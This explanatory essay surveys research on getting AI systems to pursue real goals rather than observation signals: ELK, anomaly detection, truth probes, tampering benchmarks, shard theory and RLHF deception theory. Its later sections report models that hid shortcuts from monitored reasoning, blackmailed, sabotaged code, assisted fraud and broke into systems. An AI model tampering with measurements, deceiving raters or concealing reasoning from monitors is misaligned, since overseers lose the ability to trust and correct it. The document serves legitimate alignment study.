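By November 2022 ARC was trying a different approach. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano proposed asking why the predictor expects to see a diamond on camera. Researchers would collect scenes where the diamond really stays in the vault and explain the predicted images in terms of the network's weights. They would then test whether the same explanation holds for a new plan. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture doesn't change, but the light no longer reflects off the same stable arrangement of atoms, so the test would flag the plan as an anomaly.

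This approach needs trusted examples of the normal case but no labelled examples of tampering. It also needs a precise definition of an explanation and a way to find explanations, and ARC had neither. Even with both, the test could raise false alarms, because an AI that saves the diamond in an unfamiliar way also keeps it on camera for an unusual reason.

This idea is now "mostly on the back burner" at ARC, and nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) by the ARC researcher Mike Winer. ARC now plans to analyse a network's weights to estimate how often it would behave catastrophically, and then train the network to lower that estimate. Ordinary tests can miss such behaviour if it is very rare or appears only outside training. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the explanations behind such an estimate could be as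 large and unreadable as the network itself, because only an algorithm would need to use them.

ARC's main published result so far concerns networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a method that estimates a network's average output without running it on any input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The method doesn't yet work on trained networks, and only trained networks contain any information about diamonds.

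Christiano announced in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he had come back as executive director. He thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding such explanations is practical. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. His 50% estimate from 2021 was about whether ELK could be solved at all, so the new figure doesn't revise it. He still believes that explanations could let designers define a training objective by what causes the observations, which would address the vault problem directly, but ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently. If the new approach fails, he thinks ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

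### Looking for truth inside language models

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read what a model knows directly from its activations, without human labels, so that human mistakes couldn't affect the result. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

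For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the method runs the model on one text that answers yes and another that answers no. It subtracts the average activations of each group, to remove the difference between the words "yes" and "no" themselves. A probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the yes text and p⁻ for the no text. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

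L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises uncertain answers, where neither probability is close to 0. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the first term is zero but the second is 0.25.

CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations therefore contained correct information that the model's answers didn't reflect.

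In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that the CCS loss doesn't single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, a probe could set p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with the property, and the reverse for all others. Both terms of the loss would then be exactly zero. The proof shows only that such a probe can exist, so they also tested which probes CCS finds in practice.

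Researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes separated the two words perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone agrees with and presented a randomly chosen opinion of each review as hers. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's. The activations still contained information about the review, but Alice's opinion was more prominent.

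The Alice result is the closest of these to ARC's worry, because a probe meant to find what the model knows found what someone in the text believes. The effect appeared in a model that had not been trained to follow instructions. In a model that had, it was equally clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion emphatically. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

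Labelled examples can rule out directions that track irrelevant features, such as whether the text contains the word "banana" or "shed". *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), for example, computes a direction for correct answers from the average difference in activations over 50 labelled examples. Such directions can still fail on other kinds of statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements classified them almost perfectly from the fourth layer onward, but between the fourth and tenth layers they classified nearly all negated statements backwards. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds.

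Using labels also brings back the original ambiguity between what the model knows and what people would believe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in more capable models, and suggests that the probes are probably detecting the overlap between what people widely believe and what is true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that human labels may not match what a model has learned. People can check a map and label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false, but this doesn't establish how the model would classify it. On facts that people already know, a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers, so a high score there can't be used to distinguish them.

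### Tests in which the observations are wrong

A better test needs cases where the researchers know the truth but the signals available for training are wrong. The nonprofit Redwood Research built four datasets of such cases, described in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). One turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. A "protector" and a "robber" each run code on a list that initially contains a diamond, and the program then prints three measurements: the list's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and a description of its contents. In one example, the protector alters the code that reports the shine and the description, and the robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, so all three measurements wrongly indicate that the diamond is still there.

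The dataset's training data include 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 40% of the untrusted programs every measurement is positive and the diamond is there, and in another 10% every measurement is positive but the diamond is gone. A detector starts from a model that predicts the measurements well, and has to tell these two groups apart without correct labels for the untrusted programs. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random program from the first group above a random one from the second, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

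Roger and colleagues developed techniques that beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but fell short of the maximum score. A model trained on the correct labels did well on the diamond task, so the main obstacle was the lack of those labels. These results are better evidence about ELK than a truth probe's score on known facts, because a detector that only predicts the measurements fails when they have been tampered with. The test is still mild, because the researchers wrote the tampering code themselves, and an AI trained to get good measurements might tamper with them in very different ways.

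Researchers have also tried a practical version of Christiano's anomaly detection. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports on detectors that use a model's internal features to flag cases unlike those in its training environment, so that people can investigate or discard those cases. The detectors worked very well on some tasks but not all.

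## Can training make a system pursue the thing itself rather than the signal for it?

Even if the SmartVault's predictor has a variable for "the diamond is safe" and the owner can find that variable, the AI may still choose actions to get the right camera picture rather than to keep the diamond safe. This is the motivation problem that Ngo raised. Yudkowsky's best-known argument that nobody can solve it with current methods is in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from AI far more capable than people.

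### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky argues in item 18 that a high reward doesn't guarantee that the AI did what people wanted. The people who give the reward are part of the causal chain that produces it, so an AI can get the same reward by deceiving them, corrupting them, or replacing them with something else that sends the signal. He concludes that a very capable AI would kill its operators even if it had learned to want exactly what training rewarded.

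Yudkowsky generalises the point in item 19. He writes that no known method uses loss functions (formulas that score a system's outputs during training), sensory inputs or rewards to direct an AI at "latent events and objects and properties in the environment". Current methods, so far as they work, aim a system at fairly simple functions of its inputs and rewards. He thinks all such targets are lethal if a powerful enough AI pursues them. Nobody knows a function of a webcam's images that has a high value only in worlds where the people outside the webcam's view are safe. He calls this problem a fact about the environment, so a different optimiser would not change it.

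According to nearby items on the list, even a perfect signal would not ensure that a system pursues the thing itself. Natural selection favoured human ancestors strictly for reproductive success, yet people use contraception. Training can correct wrong beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but nothing corrects a goal that fits the reward in every training case and differs from it elsewhere.

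Yudkowsky concedes that "Humans ended up pointing to their environments at least partially". Parents, for example, want their children to be safe and would not accept a convincing illusion of safety. He allows that an AI's goal could refer to the environment in the same way, by accident, but says designers lack a method for choosing what the goal refers to. He thinks a textbook from a hundred years in the future would probably contain simple ideas that work for this.

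The argument shows that reward is a function of observations, but not that a system trained on reward will have a goal that is also a function of observations. The example of natural selection suggests that a system's goals can differ from its training signal. Yudkowsky expects them to differ in ways nobody chose, while his critics think designers can influence how they differ.

### Shard theory

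Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's shard theory starts from what reward does inside a learner. In reinforcement learning, a system becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that led to reward. Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward therefore strengthens whatever computations produced the behaviour, and that the system need not want reward. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes a baby who happens to taste juice. The sugar triggers reward, which strengthens the impulse to reach for juice. As the child learns more about the world, that impulse grows into a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. This shard refers to juice itself, including juice hidden behind a fridge door.

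Shard theorists think natural selection is a poor guide to what training does, because selection acted on genes and never adjusted anyone's brain directly. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, says the theory focuses on similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. On this view, the human case that Yudkowsky treats as an accident is the best available evidence about what reward produces.

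Turner applied the theory to MIRI's old test case in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). In his imagined training process, a network first learns to predict images and text, and so forms a concept of "diamond". It then controls a robot and learns to imitate people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. Next, the trainers reward the robot for approaching a diamond. Because the network already has the concept, a small change to it is enough to produce the rule "if a diamond is nearby, approach it".

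At first, a robot that approached any shiny object would earn the same reward as one that approached only diamonds. So the trainers replace the diamond with other objects and penalise the robot for approaching those. They do this before the AI knows it is in training, because after that it could behave well just to protect its goals. The tasks then get harder, from walking to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and solving difficult real-world mazes, and each ends with the robot near a diamond. Turner expects the repeated reward to keep strengthening decisions that use the diamond concept, so that stranger concepts don't displace it. Eventually the AI understands its training and resists any change that would lead to fewer diamonds.

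In the story the AI also kills everyone, which Turner allows because he only wants to know whether training can select a goal. He says he made up many of the details, and he lists open questions, such as what "near" would mean if a robot that wants to be near diamonds discovers that it is a program running in a server farm. He later added that the story isn't about building an AI that maximises diamonds and nothing else, which he thinks would be extremely hard.

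Turner's answer to item 18 is that the reward only has to be right about the situations the AI meets before it can protect its own goals, not about every plan a superintelligence might invent. That requirement is much weaker, but still demanding.

### Objections to the diamond story

Nate Soares argued in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* that a robot whose training is always about diamonds would never learn to think well enough to become dangerous. He added that if it did acquire a diamond-like goal, it would also acquire goals about glittering things, cut stones and closeness to diamonds. Turner accepted that the diamond shard might not form properly and called this a primary way his story could fail. He expected fairly simple changes to training to fix the problem, which he regarded as a research question rather than a fatal flaw.

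One commenter raised a version of ARC's human-simulator problem. If people's mistakes about diamonds follow a simple pattern, an AI can learn "whatever people take for a diamond" without a full model of the people labelling the objects. Turner's object-swapping can't prevent this, because the trainers never penalise the AI for approaching a fake that fools them.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Turner and colleagues, 2023) gives shard theory some support. The theory predicts that a network will learn several goals that depend on context. The network in this experiment was trained on mazes that always had cheese near the top-right corner. In new mazes where the cheese was elsewhere, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Eleven channels in the network tracked the cheese, and editing them partly controlled where the network went.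 But training had never separated the cheese from the corner, and the network learned to pursue both to some extent. The cheese was also visible in every image, so the experiment didn't test whether training can produce a goal about something latent.

Turner's later work suggests that his own account is harder to put into practice. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal, Turner and a colleague gave a model tasks with a prompt that encouraged cheating. They discarded every answer that cheated, then trained the model on the rest with that prompt removed. The model cheated more afterwards, even though it had trained only on honest answers. The reasoning in those answers still discussed cheating, and training had strengthened that too. The researchers concluded that trainers may need to reinforce the right reasons as well as the right outcomes. This fits the claim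 that reward strengthens computations, but it also means that correct rewards can strengthen the wrong ones.

Much of this debate has relied on stories about what training would do. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Such measurements could test whether a concept like "diamond" gains influence over decisions in the way Turner describes.

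### How the brain attaches value to concepts

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a more detailed account of how people come to care about things outside their heads. He divides the brain into two parts. One, which includes the cortex, learns a model of the world during a person's life. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn circuits that calculate rewards from signals such as sweetness and pain but have no concept of a cake or a friend.

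Byrnes gives the example of someone tasting prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, for the first time. The sugar triggers reward, and the brain assigns more value to the concepts active in the world-model at that moment, including the new concept of this cake. From then on, plans that involve the cake seem attractive before the person tastes anything. Because the value is now attached to a latent variable, it can motivate someone to open a box they think contains the cake, even when they can't see inside.

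This gives a mechanism for Yudkowsky's accident, but Byrnes doesn't think it is easy to control which concept acquires value. The brain could assign the value to the café or to the pleasant feeling instead of the cake, and some people do end up pursuing pleasure for its own sake. A concept that has acquired value can also change or disappear as the world-model improves, and a capable learner can influence its own later training by avoiding experiences that would change what it wants.

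In 2023 Byrnes outlined a plan he called mediocre, in which designers find the concept of "human flourishing" in an AI's world-model and directly assign it a high value. This avoids rewarding the AI for appearances, but it requires access to the AI's concepts, which ARC and others have struggled to get. Byrnes was also unsure how an AI guided by a loose bundle of learned associations would act in situations no person has ever considered.

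His more recent posts are more pessimistic about ordinary rewards. In *"Behaviorist" RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming* (2025), he considers rewards that depend only on an AI's visible actions and effects. If trainers punish an AI whenever they catch it stealing, "don't steal" and "don't get caught" fit the reward equally well. He argues that human social instincts respond partly to a person's own thoughts, as when someone feels proud imagining a friend's approval, and he wants researchers to look for rewards that work more like this.

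*Perils of Under- vs Over-Sculpting AGI Desires* (2025) describes another dilemma. If rewards keep correcting what an AI wants, its desires will come to match the reward function, flaws included. If the corrections stop early, the AI keeps its first crude desires, which may lead to strange results. Turner's story depends on the corrections stopping early, since the AI itself blocks further changes. Byrnes's account is a hypothesis about neuroscience, which he applies to future AI that learns as the brain does. It is less clear how far the account applies to language models, which get most of their concepts and habits from imitating text.

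### What people reward when they see only part of what happened

Theorists disagree about which goals training creates, but they can work out mathematically which behaviour earns the most reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which people compare an AI's outputs and training rewards the kind they prefer. The paper assumes that raters see only part of what happens, form beliefs about the rest, and tend to prefer whatever they believe went better. With unlimited comparisons, training then rewards behaviour according to how good raters expect it to be, given what they saw.

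For any way of behaving, let J be its true average value and J_obs the average value raters believe it has. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which they overestimate it and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Suppose training finds the behaviour with the highest J_obs, but this behaviour has a lower J than the best one available. Its J_obs is at least as high as the best behaviour's, so it must have a larger E⁺ or a smaller E⁻. Lang and colleagues call having a larger E⁺ deceptive inflation. An AI does this when it fakes the vault's camera feed, or when it hides the error messages after failing to install a program.

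The second result is called overjustification, in which the AI does the task less well in order to make a good impression. Suppose (the figures are illustrative) that guarding the diamond in the dark works with probability 0.8, but the owner can't see much and rates the plan at 0.5. Leaving the lights on helps the robbers, so the probability falls to 0.7, but the owner can see what happened and rates the plan at 0.7. Training therefore favours leaving the lights on, although the AI hasn't deceived anyone.

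Designers could try to correct for what the raters can't see. Lang and colleagues showed that if designers know exactly how raters form their beliefs, they can sometimes work out the true value of every outcome from the feedback, up to a constant. In other cases, many different values fit the feedback equally well, however much of it there is. The theorem supports item 18 quite directly, because under its assumptions human feedback can reward deception even if nobody makes a careless mistake. But it describes the behaviour that earns the most reward, and real training may not find that behaviour or produce a system that seeks it. Experiments have found a milder version of the problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that feedback training made a model better at convincing people with limited time that its answers were right, without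 making it better at answering correctly.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Errors in the signal would matter less if a capable model learned what its supervisors meant and ignored their mistakes. A team at OpenAI led by Collin Burns tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). People can't yet supervise a model much more capable than themselves, so the team used a small model as the supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included.

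Their measure is the performance gap recovered, which compares the student with its supervisor and with the same student trained on correct labels:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 60%. A student that copied all its supervisor's mistakes would recover 0% of that gap.

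The results depended on the task. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when an extra term in the loss favored its own confident answers over the labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors but sometimes more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in ability. Results were poorest for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, where students usually recovered about 10%. Of the three tasks, this is the closest to training an AI on human approval.

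Burns's team warned that the experiment may be easier than the real problem. A large model has learned so much about people that it may imitate their mistakes much more easily than a small model's. Its training text also contains many examples of people doing the experiment's tasks correctly, but nobody has written down correct answers to questions beyond human understanding. Both differences would make ARC's human simulator more likely in practice than in the experiment.

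Later studies give reasons to take the first warning seriously. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that students gain more when they and their supervisors know different things, and that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (2025), Yang and colleagues gave students two conflicting objectives. Some students behaved well in cases their supervisors understood and badly in cases their supervisors didn't, and the problem grew with the gap in ability between student and supervisor.

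### Findings from the laboratories

Google found a recent example of training that changed the signal more than the behaviour. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well as to its solutions. Over the training run, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to explain why Google avoids training on a model's written reasoning.

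In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The penalized run was small and not part of any released model, but it is a clear case of training on a proxy. The trainers wanted the model to take fewer shortcuts, but part of the effect was that it mentioned them less often.

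Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of fictional dilemmas in which it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI's answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%.

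A different dataset did as well with 28 times less text. In it, a user asks the AI for advice about a dilemma they face, and the AI takes no action itself. The resulting model also did better on a separate set of audits than models trained on close copies of the test. Another experiment cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. A habit learned for one kind of test would not easily explain these improvements, because the training hardly resembled the test. Like Azarbal and Turner's experiment, they suggest that the reasons in the training data matter as well as the actions.

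Other evidence from Anthropic is less favourable. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published in July by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, described leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in test scenarios. Anthropic's models have also broken into real systems, which the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed partly to a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. These findings don't contradict Kutasov's, which came from older models and mostly one family of dilemmas. Together they suggest that training sometimes teaches a model the intended concept, but developers can't yet predict when.

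The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). The lower rate is good news, but a model could achieve it either by pursuing the task itself or by learning which shortcuts its developers notice. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, considered current models fairly well aligned, but noted that people could still check the models' behavior and correct the failures they found. He thought the hard version of the alignment problem begins when people can't do that, and that developers had not yet reached it.

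### Why computer-checked proofs are a different case

AI systems have become very good at proving mathematical theorems, but this doesn't show whether training has taught them to pursue valid proofs or only a proof checker's approval. When a checker accepts a proof, the proof is valid, apart from rare faults in the checker, so rewarding the checker's approval is very nearly the same as rewarding what people want. The main remaining gap is whether the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, which they can check by reading it. A system that cares only about approval will therefore do the same thing as one that cares about valid proofs.

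Automated alignment research has a similar limit. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because public benchmarks can measure success, unlike tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting a model's latent knowledge. No benchmark can yet reliably measure whether a model is pursuing the diamond itself.
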